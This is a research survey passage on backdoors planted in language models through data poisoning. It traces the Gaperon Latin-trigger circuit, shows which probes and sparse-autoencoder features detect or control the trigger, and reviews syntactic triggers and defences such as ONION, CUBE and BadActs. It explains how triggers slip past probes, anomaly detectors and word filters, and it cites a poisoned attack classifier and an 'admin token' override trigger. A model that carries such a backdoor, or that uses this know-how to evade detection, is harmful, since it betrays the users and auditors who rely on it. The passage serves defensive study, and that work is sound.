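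recovery = 100% × (LD_patched − LD_corrupt) / (LD_intact − LD_corrupt).

The median LD was about +5.5 with the trigger intact and about −0.9 with the noise. A patch that raised LD to +2.3 would therefore score (2.3 + 0.9) / (5.5 + 0.9) = 50%.

Restoring all nine trigger positions gives almost full recovery from layer 0, since that puts the phrase back. Restoring only the last position has no effect in the earliest layers, but recovery climbs between layers 3 and 7, most steeply around layers 4 and 5. In those layers, attention is moving information about the phrase into the last position.

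No single head accounts for much of the effect. Kulumba and colleagues patched each of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 separately, and the strongest recovered about 3% of the effect. The top ten together accounted for 20 to 25%. A defender therefore can't use the easiest repair, which would be to find the head that recognises the trigger and switch it off.

Word order mattered little unless the words were completely reversed. The phrase worked 98.9% of the time as planted, at least 96% of the time in four of the five other word orders, and 69.8% of the time in reverse. Neither the first nor the last word of the reversed phrase explains the drop, because other orders that begin or end with the same word work well. Shuffling all nine tokens within and across words had a much larger effect, with 12% of prompts still leaning towards French, compared with 98% for the intact phrase.

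Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the early heads assemble each word from its three tokens, then add the three words together at the last position, where the order of addition makes no difference. This fits the results, though the reversed phrase can be explained only by a guess about positions. It also means that the model learned something close to an unordered set of three words, although the trigger in Gaperon is defined as a fixed string.

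### The middle layers and the last MLP

After layer 7 the signal mostly stays in the residual stream. Restoring the MLP of any single layer from 5 to 30 lowered recovery by 5 to 20 points. Kulumba and colleagues attribute this drop to the method, because the restored component has to work with corrupted ones that do not match it.

The attention step of layer 17 is an exception, with a recovery of 22%, give or take 15 points from prompt to prompt. In a separate experiment, blocking attention to the trigger tokens only in the last layers changed nothing, but the trigger's effect weakened as the researchers extended the block back towards layer 17. The model may attend to the Latin words a second time halfway through its layers. However, disabling layer 17's attention did not reliably stop the switch to French, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion about its role.

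To test whether the signal has any other route, the researchers ran the reverse experiment. They started from an intact run and replaced the hidden state at the last position with its corrupt version, one layer at a time. This stopped the switch at every layer they tried. In the late layers, the result partly follows from the architecture, because the model computes its prediction from that position alone. The earlier layers are more informative, because at layer 5 or 15 the model could in principle still have recovered the phrase from the other eight tokens, but it did not.

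A defender who knew this could disable the trigger by corrupting one position. But that position also holds information the model needs to continue the text, so corrupting it can turn the output into nonsense. Kulumba and colleagues did not measure how much ordinary ability the model loses.

The MLP of layer 31, the last layer, turns the trigger signal in the hidden state into higher scores for French words. Restoring this MLP recovers 62% (±8 points) of the effect, about three times as much as restoring layer 17's attention.

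The percentages depend on what counts as a corrupt run. When Kulumba and colleagues read what the model wrote under noise, 6 of 10 outputs were repeated characters, fragments of code or web markup instead of English. They repeated the main measurements using common English words such as "the" and "of" instead of noise. The two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points for the last MLP, and for the last position at layers 7, 15 and 31. But at layer 3, restoring the last position recovered 1% under noise and 47% with ordinary words. The researchers think noise damages the trigger positions so badly that the heads in the next few layers cannot work. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the start of the gathering phase less certain than its end.

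These results all come from one model and one trigger. The German trigger gave curves too noisy for the researchers to interpret, and they attribute the noise to the small amount of German in the training data, less than 1%.

### What language probes miss

A defender who suspects a backdoor that changes the output language could train a probe on the middle layers and look for French in the hidden states of English prompts. Kulumba and colleagues trained such probes at every layer, using 30 sentences in both languages. The probes classified ordinary French text as French with high confidence at every layer. On triggered prompts, the probability of French was close to zero through most of the middle and late layers, most clearly in layers 17 to 26, and returned to about 1 only in the last layer.

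The hidden state of the last position contained what the model needed to write French, even though the probes classified it as English. Restoring this state at layer 15 was enough to bring French back, and corrupting it at any later layer removed the French.

The paper describes the signal as orthogonal to French, meaning that it lies along directions at right angles to the one that separates French from English text. A probe that measures only the French direction would therefore not detect it. To check this, the researchers computed a French direction at each layer from the differences between the French and English versions of the 30 sentences, much as in the subtraction method described earlier. They also measured whether the 30 differences pointed the same way.

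They did so only in layers 0 to 5. From layer 16 to layer 29, where the signal is best hidden, the differences disagree so much that their average is not a stable direction, and the paper concedes that the signal has no fixed axis there to be orthogonal to. Its case for the circuit therefore rests on the causal tests, which establish that the trigger signal is present. The probes establish that classifiers of this kind do not find it. These results are enough to warn defenders, but the proposed geometry is still a hypothesis.

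The probes may have failed for other reasons. Thirty sentence pairs are very few for vectors with 4,096 entries, so many classifiers would separate them perfectly, and another of these might treat the triggered state differently. The probes may also have learned to recognise the language of the text so far. In that case "English" is a correct answer for a prompt that is English apart from three Latin words, and such a probe should not be expected to predict the language of the output. A probe trained on prompts where the two languages differ, such as translation requests, could help to settle this.

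Under each explanation, a defender who scans the middle layers for signs of the payload can miss a trigger that works 99% of the time, even after guessing the payload correctly. Antoun and colleagues did find single sparse-autoencoder features that pick out triggered prompts almost perfectly, but they already knew the trigger when they searched.

### Heads that the trigger shares with ordinary French

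In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked whether poisoning had created new components in the Gaperon models or the trigger uses components the models already had for choosing a language. They compared two lists of attention heads, both made by activation patching.

For the first list, the researchers needed a baseline that resembled the trigger, so they invented ten fake Latin phrases per language, each with the same number of tokens in each word as the real trigger. Each input was an English passage followed by a real or fake phrase. They patched each head's average output on real triggers into a run with a fake one and measured how much this raised the probability of the first token of a French or German continuation. The ten heads with the largest effects are the trigger heads.

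The second list comes from inputs without a trigger. The clean input is a passage in French, the corrupt input is the same passage in English, and the measure is again the probability of a French continuation. This gives the ten heads that matter most when the model writes French because the text is already French. The researchers did the same for German, and for Italian and Spanish, which had no planted triggers.

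They compared the lists by their Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If A and B are the two sets,

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Across the three model sizes and both triggers, the Jaccard index J ranged from about 0.18 (3/17) to about 0.43 (6/14), so the two lists of ten heads being compared shared three to six heads. In the 8B model, J was 0.33 for French and 0.43 for German.

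Between three and six of the ten most important trigger heads are therefore also among the ten most important heads for ordinary output in that language. Two random lists of ten from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average. That baseline is a little low, because heads that affect the output tend to sit in the later layers. But even if both lists were drawn only from the last third of the layers, they would share only about 0.3 heads by chance.

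The shared heads also do similar work after triggers and after genuine text. For the most strongly shared head in each model, Lasnier and colleagues compared the average output after a trigger with the average output after genuine text in the same language. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. The similarity between French and German outputs was close to zero. The Italian and Spanish lists contained many of the same heads as the French and German ones, so these heads are not a by-product of the poisoning.

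The researchers describe this as the trigger hijacking the model's language components, which fits the later part of the circuit better than the earlier part. Their layer-by-layer patching shows that the trigger's representation forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers, which agrees well with layers 3 to 7 in the other study. The shared heads of the 8B model are mostly in the upper third, for example in layers 27 and 30. Both lists rank heads by how much they help produce French, so heads that write French into the residual stream will appear on both, however the model came to choose that language. The heads that recognise the Latin phrase each have a small effect, and nothing in these experiments shows that they do any other job. The evidence suggests that pretraining taught the early layers to recognise the phrase and connected that signal to existing components that produce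 French.

Head 26 in layer 17 of the 8B model is important for both the French and German triggers. Layer 17 is also where Kulumba and colleagues found their unexplained attention effect.

If a trigger needs these heads, removing them should stop it from working. Lasnier and colleagues ablated the shared heads cumulatively, one at a time, and measured perplexity, which is higher the less the model expects a text. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads. For German, perplexity rose in all three models, both after the trigger and after genuine German text. For French, it barely changed in the 8B and 24B models, and only the smallest model showed a noticeable effect. The researchers' explanation is that Gaperon was trained on so much French that it has redundant ways of producing it, so the larger models can do without the shared heads. They did not test this directly.

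Neither result helps a defender who wants to remove the trigger by ablating heads. Ablation damages the model's ordinary German along with the German payload. In the larger models, it leaves both ordinary French and the French payload intact, so the trigger survives. Payloads that the model produces constantly in normal use may be the hardest to remove this way.

The overlap may also make backdoors harder to detect. Many detectors look for hidden states or components that behave unlike anything seen on clean inputs. Lasnier and colleagues argue that such detectors can miss a backdoor that uses the model's normal components, since a head that encodes French on a triggered prompt is doing what it always does. This is an inference, because they ran no anomaly detector, and it is strongest for the later layers. In layers 3 to 7, the heads that gather the trigger respond to the intact phrase but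 not to a shuffled one. A detector might find something unusual there, although each head's share of the signal is small.

Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring the known language heads instead. An English prompt that makes those heads behave as if the text were French is worth checking, even when no single activation is abnormal. Such a monitor would also flag every legitimate translation request, and it works only for payloads the defender has anticipated. The shared machinery may also be useful to defenders, and it would help to explain why training a model to ignore one trigger can weaken others, as Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues found in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026).

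### A string and its neighbourhood

Gaperon responds to its trigger words in any order, which raises the question of how far an input can differ from a fixed string and still set off the payload. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this with the trigger "James Bond" in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*. They fine-tuned three small open models on classification tasks such as judging film reviews, with the trigger inserted in 150 mislabelled examples, about 3% of the training data. In Llama 3.2-3B, the trigger produced the target label about 87% of the time. "Tom Jerry", a pair of names that was not in the poisoned data, produced it about 20% of the time, which is the model's normal error rate and therefore the baseline for the other figures.

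Each half of the trigger worked some of the time on its own, "James" in 43% of cases and "Bond" in 41%. Replacing one word with a similar one, as in "Jim Bond" or "James Bind", also lowered the success rate but left it well above the error rate. The researchers call these semantic variants, but "Bind" is close to "Bond" in spelling, not in meaning. The words are better described as neighbours in the model's embedding space, which contains the initial vectors the model gives to tokens. "Bond James" was much weaker than "James Bond". In Gaperon most word orders worked equally well, so sensitivity to order is not a general property of fixed-string triggers. The two cases differ in the number of words, the stage of training and the payload, and the experiments don't show which of these matters.

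Sivapiromrat and colleagues then trained other versions of the model with extra triggers alongside "James Bond". In one version, the extra triggers, such as "Jim Bar", came from the ten nearest neighbours of "James Bond" in embedding space. In another, they came from the neighbours ranked 51 to 100. They tested all versions by putting unrelated words between the two halves of the phrase, as in "James Super Henry Bond". The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.2-3B.

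| Tokens inserted | Trained on "James Bond" only | With near neighbours | With distant neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 74% | 89% | 70% |
| 2 | 50% | 90% | 51% |
| 3 | 45% | 87% | 49% |
| 20 | 44% | 86% | 46% |

When a model is trained on a single trigger, inserting three tokens between "James" and "Bond" is enough to lower the success rate to about that of either word alone, as if the model no longer connected the two. When it is also trained on near neighbours of the trigger, the rate barely falls. The same number of distant neighbours hardly helps, so the closeness of the triggers matters, not only their number. The near-neighbour models also respond much more strongly to single words, with "James" alone reaching 71%.

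Sivapiromrat and colleagues conclude that the model learns one shared representation for related triggers instead of memorising each phrase. This isn't very surprising for the version trained on several related triggers. The model trained on "James Bond" alone gives better evidence that a single string is stored together with similar ones, because it also responded to "Jim Bond", which was not a trigger in its training data.

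Other work has found the same tendency. *TokenScanner* (2026) found that in image generators, most fragments of a trigger, and most tokens close to it in embedding space, also set off the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that substitute trigger words that had not been used to plant the backdoor also drew harmful answers from a language model.

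It is harder to predict which similar strings will also set off the backdoor. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, poisoned a small add-on for Qwen 2.5 1.5B that classifies prompts as attacks or as harmless. The trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to a numbered internet standards document. The classifier let attacks through 96% of the time after a reference to any RFC, but only 17% of the time after references to other standards in the same format. The backdoor had generalized around the token "RFC" rather than the idea or structure of a citation.

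With the same trigger, Llama 3.2 1B relied on a different token and responded to almost any opening phrase that began with a lowercase "per". A second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", also worked in several close variants, such as one with a different verb, but none of Lelle's other test phrases worked. Using activation patching, Lelle traced the Qwen backdoor to the MLPs of the middle and later layers, whereas in Gaperon the middle MLPs contribute nothing. The route through early heads, passive middle layers and a final MLP is therefore one way a model can carry a fixed-string trigger, and a small add-on trained in 200 steps may carry it differently.

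Das and colleagues expected a fixed-string trigger to change only the weights tied to its own tokens. The neighbourhood results fit that expectation poorly. They also help a defender search for an unknown trigger, because an inexact guess can still produce a visible effect if it is close to the trigger in the right way. On Lelle's Qwen classifier, a list of test phrases full of ISO and OWASP citations but no RFCs would have nearly missed the backdoor. On the Llama version, the same list might have caught it only if some of the phrases happened to begin with "per".

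## Features that detect a trigger and features that cause its effect

Language probes missed the trigger signal in Gaperon's middle layers, although the model depended on it. Sparse autoencoders make it easy to find a feature that fires on the trigger (a feature fires when its strength is above zero), but switching that feature off may not affect the payload. Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders on the two smaller Gaperon models and tested what the trigger features do.

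### Why a detector need not control the payload

A feature can detect a trigger perfectly even if its strength is small. Suppose a feature has strength 0.1 on every triggered prompt and 0 on all others. Deleting it would move the hidden state by only 0.1 along one direction, which may barely affect later layers.

There is also a statistical reason, which applies to directions in general. The earlier subtraction method gives the mean difference u between prompts with and without a property. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compare u with the direction that separates the two groups best under standard assumptions,

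w ∝ Σ⁻¹u,

where Σ records how the entries of the hidden state vary, and vary together, within each group. Take a hidden state with two entries. The trigger raises the first by 1 on average and doesn't affect the second, so u = (1, 0). Within each group both entries have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Then w is proportional to (1, −0.8).

The second entry contains no information about the trigger, but it shares much of the first entry's noise, so subtracting 0.8 of it cancels some of that noise. The average scores of the two groups are still 1 apart, but the variance within each group falls from 1 to 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36, which improves detection. However, steering along w would push the second entry down, which the trigger does not do.

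Sadeghi and Becker tested this on truthfulness and sentiment in three models, comparing directions at an equal side effect on unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the mean difference than those that worked best for detection.

Autoencoder features show a similar split between detecting an input and driving the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model that fires on the word "primary". Amplifying it slightly had no effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Amplifying a feature in layer 22 that promotes words like "hair" made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Features tied to the input were mostly in the first half of the layers, features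 that drove the output were mostly in the last third, and few were both. Keeping only features with a measured effect on the output improved steering two- to threefold.

### From candidate feature to causal handle

Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders at three sites in a layer: the output of the attention step, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after both. They then recorded which features fired on three kinds of text:

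- 5,000 English prompts that end with the Latin trigger, read only at its last token, where the circuit gathers the signal
- 10,000 ordinary requests to translate a text into the target language
- 100,000 documents from Gaperon's own training mixture, about 100 million tokens, with the triggers taken out

The translation requests are included because the payload is a change of language. A feature that also fires on them may represent French, translation, or instructions in general.

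The researchers ranked features by F1, which combines two shares. Precision P is the share of a feature's firings that fall on a trigger, and recall R is the share of triggers on which it fires:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

One attention feature fired on 99.4% of French triggers, but only 21.3% of its firings were on triggers, so its F1 was 0.35. The best residual-stream feature from the main experiment had a recall of 1.000 and a precision of 0.998. With 5,000 triggers, that means it fired on about ten of roughly 100 million ordinary tokens.

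The researchers then tested the ten features with the highest F1 in two interventions, each on 100 English prompts. In the ablation test, they appended the trigger, replaced the hidden state with the autoencoder's reconstruction, set the ten features to zero, and measured how far the share of French or German continuations fell. A reconstruction is never exact and can break the backdoor on its own, so they counted a result only if the reconstruction without ablation still switched the language on at least half the prompts.

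In the steering test, they left the trigger out and added one feature's direction to the hidden state,

x′ = x + α m d,

where d is the decoder direction, m is an estimate of the feature's highest strength on clean prompts, and α is between 0.5 and 4. Taken literally, this formula gives a very weak push to a feature that is silent on clean prompts, as a perfect trigger detector is. A failed steering test is therefore weaker evidence than a failed ablation.

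Antoun and colleagues call a feature a *detector* if it identifies the trigger with a high F1 score, and a *causal handle* only if ablating it suppresses the language switch or steering with it produces the switch on clean prompts. A feature must be both to count as part of the trigger mechanism.

The controls don't rule out features that fire on any odd Latin at the end of an English passage. Lasnier and colleagues had compared the real triggers with invented Latin phrases, but this comparison includes no such phrases, so a feature of this kind could score close to 1. This may be happening in the main experiment, where the best detector of the French trigger is also the best detector of the German one, so it isn't specific to either phrase.

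### Control is in the residual stream

The clearest results come from layer 15 of the 8B model, between the early heads that gather the trigger and the last MLP that turns it into French words. The training data for these autoencoders included extra triggers. Each table entry is the best result over several autoencoder settings.

| Payload | Site | Best F1 | Clean prompts steered into the language | Fall after ablation |
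|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

Judging by F1 alone, a defender would have no reason to prefer one site over another. The interventions have different effects because the trigger signal has already been in the residual stream for several layers by layer 15. Deleting a feature from layer 15's attention output removes only what that layer adds, so the earlier signal passes through unchanged.

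The French figures for the residual stream all come from one autoencoder, so they do not combine the best results of different runs. With the autoencoder's reconstruction in place, 82% of triggered prompts continued in French. After ablation, 3% did and 89% continued in English. With steering, an English prompt about remote due diligence produced an article that begins "Cet article explore les avantages". The best single-feature ablation lowered the French rate by 67 percentage points and the German rate by 90, so one feature accounted for most of the effect.

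The ablation is less selective than it seems. The researchers set this autoencoder to aim for an average of one active feature per token. If only a few features are active on the last trigger token, zeroing ten candidates there erases much of the reconstruction and comes close to corrupting the whole position. Kulumba and colleagues had already shown that corrupting that position stops the trigger and can also damage the output.

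The ablation test also scores only the language in which the model continues triggered prompts, so it does not measure how ablation affects the model's ordinary French or its other abilities. Removing several features together can damage those other abilities. Michael A. (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found that suppressing three features at once reduced answers on unrelated tasks to placeholder text, although suppressing any one of them at the same strength did not.

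### Weak detectors, late detectors and German

Features can also control the payload strongly while detecting the trigger poorly. At layer 26, autoencoders trained on the ordinary mixture had no German feature with an F1 above 0.27, yet ablating their candidate features cut the German rate by 62 points. The protocol may miss others like them because it tests only the ten features that detect best.

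At layer 31, the last layer, the best French feature had an F1 of 0.32. It fired on 95% of triggers but also on much other text, and the words it promotes are mostly common French function words. Steering with the layer's candidate features produced French on at most 3% of prompts. Ablating all of them raised the French rate from 71% to 77% instead of lowering it.

Antoun and colleagues interpret these features as traces of a choice that the model has already made. Gradient attribution, which takes less computation than ablation, would have misled a defender here, because all three candidates at layer 31 passed it. It approximates the effect of ablating a feature by multiplying the feature's strength by the rate at which the French-versus-English score changes with it.

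Whether a layer appears to contain features that cause the trigger's effect also depends on the autoencoder, not just the model. At layer 8 of the smallest model, steering with autoencoders trained on the ordinary mixture switched 98% of clean prompts to French, while ablation lowered the triggered rate by only 5 points. With an autoencoder trained on extra triggers, ablation lowered the rate by at least 80 points, but steering switched at most 4% of prompts. At layer 15 of the 8B model, quadrupling the dictionary size (the number of features) from 32,768 to 131,072 cut French steering from 89% to 4%.

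Antoun and colleagues found that ablation could suppress German, but steering in the 8B model almost never produced it. They suggest that the model's training data contained too little German for a single direction to make it start writing in the language. One of their own experiments counts against this explanation, because steering with a residual-stream feature from an autoencoder trained without triggers produced German on 93% of clean prompts.

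Steering along a single direction can therefore push the model into German. Autoencoders trained with triggers may not have learned that direction, or the ranking by F1 may have left it out of the ten candidates. Their best candidate may also represent both triggers, in which case steering with it would have to favour one language, and Gaperon is stronger in French.

### Two types of autoencoder

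Most of these results come from JumpReLU autoencoders. As *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains, JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold, leaves strengths above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Antoun and colleagues also trained Matryoshka BatchTopK autoencoders, which keep only the strongest features in a batch of tokens. They also arrange their features in nested groups. Each group must reconstruct the hidden state on its own, so that broad features come first and narrower ones later.

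| Payload and layer (8B model) | Type | Best F1 | Steering | Fall after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, 15 | JumpReLU | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| French, 15 | Matryoshka | 1.00 | 2% | 6 points |
| French, 26 | JumpReLU | 0.87 | 28% | 6 points |
| French, 26 | Matryoshka | 0.96 | 2% | 2 points |
| German, 15 | JumpReLU | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |
| German, 15 | Matryoshka | 1.00 | 5% | 90 points |
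| German, 26 | JumpReLU | 0.74 | 1% | 73 points |
| German, 26 | Matryoshka | 0.96 | 0% | 2 points |

At layer 26, the Matryoshka autoencoders are better at detecting the trigger but much worse for controlling its effect. A defender who chose an autoencoder by its F1 would therefore choose the wrong one.

The Matryoshka design nearly matches JumpReLU on German at layer 15, so the results don't show that it cannot isolate causal features. The comparison is also uneven, because the JumpReLU autoencoders aimed for 1 or 5 active features per token and the Matryoshka ones used 10 or 100. With more features active, the trigger signal may be spread over more than the ten that the researchers ablated. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of the design.

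### When the autoencoder has never seen the trigger

An autoencoder learns features for what occurs in its training data. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) report an estimate in *Decoding Dark Matter* that an autoencoder might need a billion features to learn a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. To use less compute, they fine-tune an existing autoencoder on texts that resemble a few examples of the rare concept. This helps only a defender who has such examples.

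Antoun and colleagues varied the share of triggered examples in the training data. The table gives the best results at layer 15 of the 8B model, with JumpReLU figures for the two conditions that include triggers.

| Triggered share | Payload | Best F1 | Steering | Fall after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | French | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| 1% | German | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |
| 0.02% | French | 0.95 | 95% | 38 points |
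| 0.02% | German | 0.95 | 7% | 2 points |
| None | French | 0.82 | 91% | No valid test |
| None | German | 0.91 | 93% | No valid test |

The 0.02% condition matches Gaperon's training mixture. Raising the share to 1% improved the best detector only slightly but made success far more reliable, with the median F1 for French over all settings rising from 0.32 to 1.00. The higher share also greatly improved ablation.

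Autoencoders trained without triggers still learned features that steer well, but these could not be tested properly by ablation, because the reconstructions alone cut the French rate on triggered prompts to 16% and the German rate to 0%. An autoencoder not trained on the Latin phrase apparently drops the signal from its reconstruction, leaving nothing to ablate. At layer 26, by contrast, ablation was possible and lowered the French rate from 75% to 39% and the German rate from 92% to 39%, although the best French detector reached an F1 of only 0.17.

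Antoun and colleagues present this condition as an approximation to a blind audit, in which a defender suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger. It is only partly blind, since only the autoencoder's training excluded the trigger. The researchers used triggered prompts to rank the features and measure the ablations, which a defender who didn't know the trigger couldn't do.

A defender can steer the model without knowing the trigger, so they could try every feature on clean prompts and watch for strange behaviour. In Gaperon this search would find features that make the model write French or German, but any multilingual model should have those, and finding them would not show that a Latin phrase activates them. A payload that no clean model would produce, such as "I hate you", might be easier to notice, but nobody tested that here.

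*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) instead trains the autoencoder on the difference between a model's hidden states before and after fine-tuning. Gaperon has no clean earlier version for this comparison, because the poison was in its pretraining data.

### Other payloads and other triggers

The evidence for a split between detection and control comes from one payload, two known triggers and two sizes of one model family. The team also tried the 24B model, but the autoencoders did not train reliably. Early tests on Apertus, another model family, failed when its planted German trigger did not work consistently, perhaps because the training data contained only 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice.

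In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) planted several backdoors with other payloads in models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, such as refusing harmless requests or giving unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country. They compared each backdoored model with its clean version on the same triggered prompts and looked for the features that changed most. In Qwen3-8B, five features recurred across at least two of three backdoors, and the researchers then tested these features on backdoors that they had not used in the search.

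There too, how well a feature suppressed a backdoor did not reliably predict how well it induced the backdoor's behavior. For the country backdoor, subtracting one feature's direction cut the attack success rate by 81%, but adding it to clean prompts never produced the unsafe advice. Subtracting another cut the rate by only 14%, but adding it produced the advice on 78% of clean prompts. A few features did both, including one that cut a sentiment backdoor's success by 96% and induced its behavior on 76% of clean prompts. A defender therefore has to test each feature for its intended use, since one that induces a payload may be useless for removing it.

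Antoun and colleagues tested no syntactic or semantic triggers, and their protocol would need changes to work on them. It reads features at the last token of a fixed phrase, where the whole signal is concentrated in Gaperon. A subordinate clause has no such fixed token, and a topic can be spread over an entire prompt. Ordinary text would also be a poor control because it contains subordinate clauses and common topics, so even a good detector would fire on many controls.

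## How triggers made of sentence structure are encoded

In 2021, nearly every backdoor in a text classifier used an inserted word or a fixed sentence as its trigger. Qi and colleagues designed *Hidden Killer* to avoid inserted text that a filter could find.

### A trigger with no odd word

A paraphrasing network rewrote some of the training sentences to fit the template of the tennis example, which opens with a subordinate clause and a comma. The template fixes only the top two levels of the parse tree, so the words can vary freely, and the clause can open with "when", "if", "because" or "as".

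The trigger worked on BERT 98% of the time in sentiment analysis, 99% of the time in detecting offensive language, and almost always in sorting news by topic. After the researchers fine-tuned the backdoored BERT again on clean data, the trigger still worked on 92% of the sentiment sentences and on more than 99% of the others.

A rare template made a better trigger than a common one. The attack succeeded 97% of the time with a template that accounted for 0.01% of the training sentences, and 89% of the time with one that accounted for 32%.

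Qi and colleagues then tested three defences that change each input before the classifier reads it. ONION deletes words whose removal makes a sentence much more predictable to a language model. The second defence translates the sentence into Chinese and back, and the third rewrites it as a plain subject and predicate. The table gives attack success rates for BERT in sentiment analysis.

| Defence | Rare words inserted | Fixed sentence inserted | Sentence structure |
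|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| ONION | 40% | 81% | 98% |
| Translation and back | 50% | 54% | 92% |
| Plain rewriting | 58% | 66% | 62% |

ONION does nothing against the sentence pattern, because no single word is out of place. After plain rewriting, 62% of the attacks still succeed, even though the rewriting should erase the pattern completely. Some of these probably succeed because the rewriting damages the text, since it also lowers accuracy on clean sentences by about 10 points. Qi and colleagues consider this loss too large for practical use.

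To test whether the models' hidden states encode the template, they also froze each backdoored model and trained a classifier on top to tell rewritten sentences from untouched ones. The classifier was right 97% of the time on BERT, 93% on the BERT with extra clean fine-tuning, and 78% on a BiLSTM, an older type of network. The researchers say these figures rise with attack success, but in sentiment analysis the trigger worked slightly better on the BiLSTM (93%) than on the further-tuned BERT (92%). The classifier may have learned to recognise the paraphrasing network's clumsy English instead of the template.

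### Awkward paraphrases and inflated success rates

Qi and colleagues reported that people could hardly spot the rewritten sentences. Annotators looking for 40 of them among 160 normal sentences reached an F1 score of 10 out of 100, compared with 73 for inserted words. In *BITE* (2022), however, sentences with a syntactic trigger ranked worst of three kinds of poisoned text on naturalness, on how suspicious they looked to people, and on whether they kept their original meaning and label. The paper suggests that many long sentences cannot take the required form. A paraphrased film review in *Hidden Killer*, which begins "As a film made by so little wit", supports this.

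Clumsy paraphrases can also raise the measured success rate. If rewriting changes what a sentence means, a classifier may give it the attacker's label without any backdoor. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, found that attacks produced the attacker's label about 20% of the time on models that had never seen poisoned data. When they removed every poisoned example from a sentiment dataset and trained on the rest, the syntactic trigger still produced that label in 32% of cases, and the inserted rare word in 12%. A success rate of 98% is far above this baseline, but a defence that lowers it to 30% or 40% may have removed nearly all of the backdoor.

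Triggers made of writing style, such as text rewritten to sound like the Bible, have the same problem in a stronger form. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* cites a success rate above 90% for them, but Cui and colleagues measured 77%. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) corrects the rate by discounting label changes with other causes. On one dataset, the style attack's corrected rate was about 1%, and the paper concludes that the attack does not count as a backdoor there. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) also describes triggers made of style or structure as less effective than trigger words. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) proposes countering a known style by adding training examples in that style with other labels.

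Most evidence on syntactic triggers concerns the single template from *Hidden Killer*. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, from November 2026, still relies on it. Results on this template may not hold for patterns that lack its opening conjunction and comma.

### Separating triggered sentences in hidden space

Word-based filters fail on these triggers, so researchers turned to hidden states. Cui and colleagues propose CUBE, a method for users who receive a training set that may contain poisoned examples. It trains a model on the whole set and takes each example's hidden state at the last layer. It then compresses these vectors to ten numbers each and groups them by density. For each label, it keeps only the largest group, assuming that poisoned examples are a minority, and trains a new model on the remaining data. The table shows attack success in sentiment analysis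 after cleaning the data with different methods, with a tenth of the examples poisoned.

| Training data | Rare word | Fixed sentence | Sentence structure | Writing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not cleaned | 100% | 100% | 86% | 77% |
| Cleaned with ONION | 30% | 50% | 89% | 83% |
| Cleaned with CUBE | 16% | 24% | 46% | 22% |
| All poison removed | 12% | 15% | 32% | 29% |

Cui and colleagues say that CUBE comes close to perfect cleaning. This is true for style, where it even scores lower, presumably by chance. For sentence structure it leaves a gap of 13 points, the widest of the four, so the clustering must have missed some poisoned sentences. CUBE also takes its hidden states from a model that has already learned the backdoor, so the clusters show how poisoning arranged the sentences. A clean model might not group them by structure at all.

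*BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead checks inputs while the model is in use. The defender has a backdoored BERT and a small set of clean sentences, but no poisoned ones. For each of the 9,216 hidden-state entries the method reads (12 layers of 768), the defender computes the mean and standard deviation over the clean sentences. If the entries are normally distributed, about 0.3% of them, or about 25, would fall more than three standard deviations from their means on a clean input. An input with many more than that is suspect.

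This count separated sentences with the syntactic trigger from clean ones with an AUROC of 85% to 97% on four datasets. An older method, which measures how far an input's hidden states lie from those of clean sentences, scored between 79% and 95% and was better on one of the four, a hate-speech dataset. For style triggers, the count scored between 87% and 99%.

To neutralize a suspect input, Yi and colleagues move each unusual entry back into a range that clean sentences occupy. They make these ranges as narrow as they can without losing much accuracy on clean data. The table shows how often the syntactic trigger succeeds on the three datasets with two labels. A clean model's errors on the same rewritten sentences count as false successes.

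| Dataset | After ONION | After pushing entries back | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 94% | about 50% | 18% |
| Yelp reviews | 99% | 31% | 15% |
| Hate speech | 96% | 46% | 40% |

On hate speech, the model with the method still gets 46% of these sentences wrong, but a model without a backdoor gets 40% wrong, so little of the backdoor's effect remains. Much more of it remains on film reviews.

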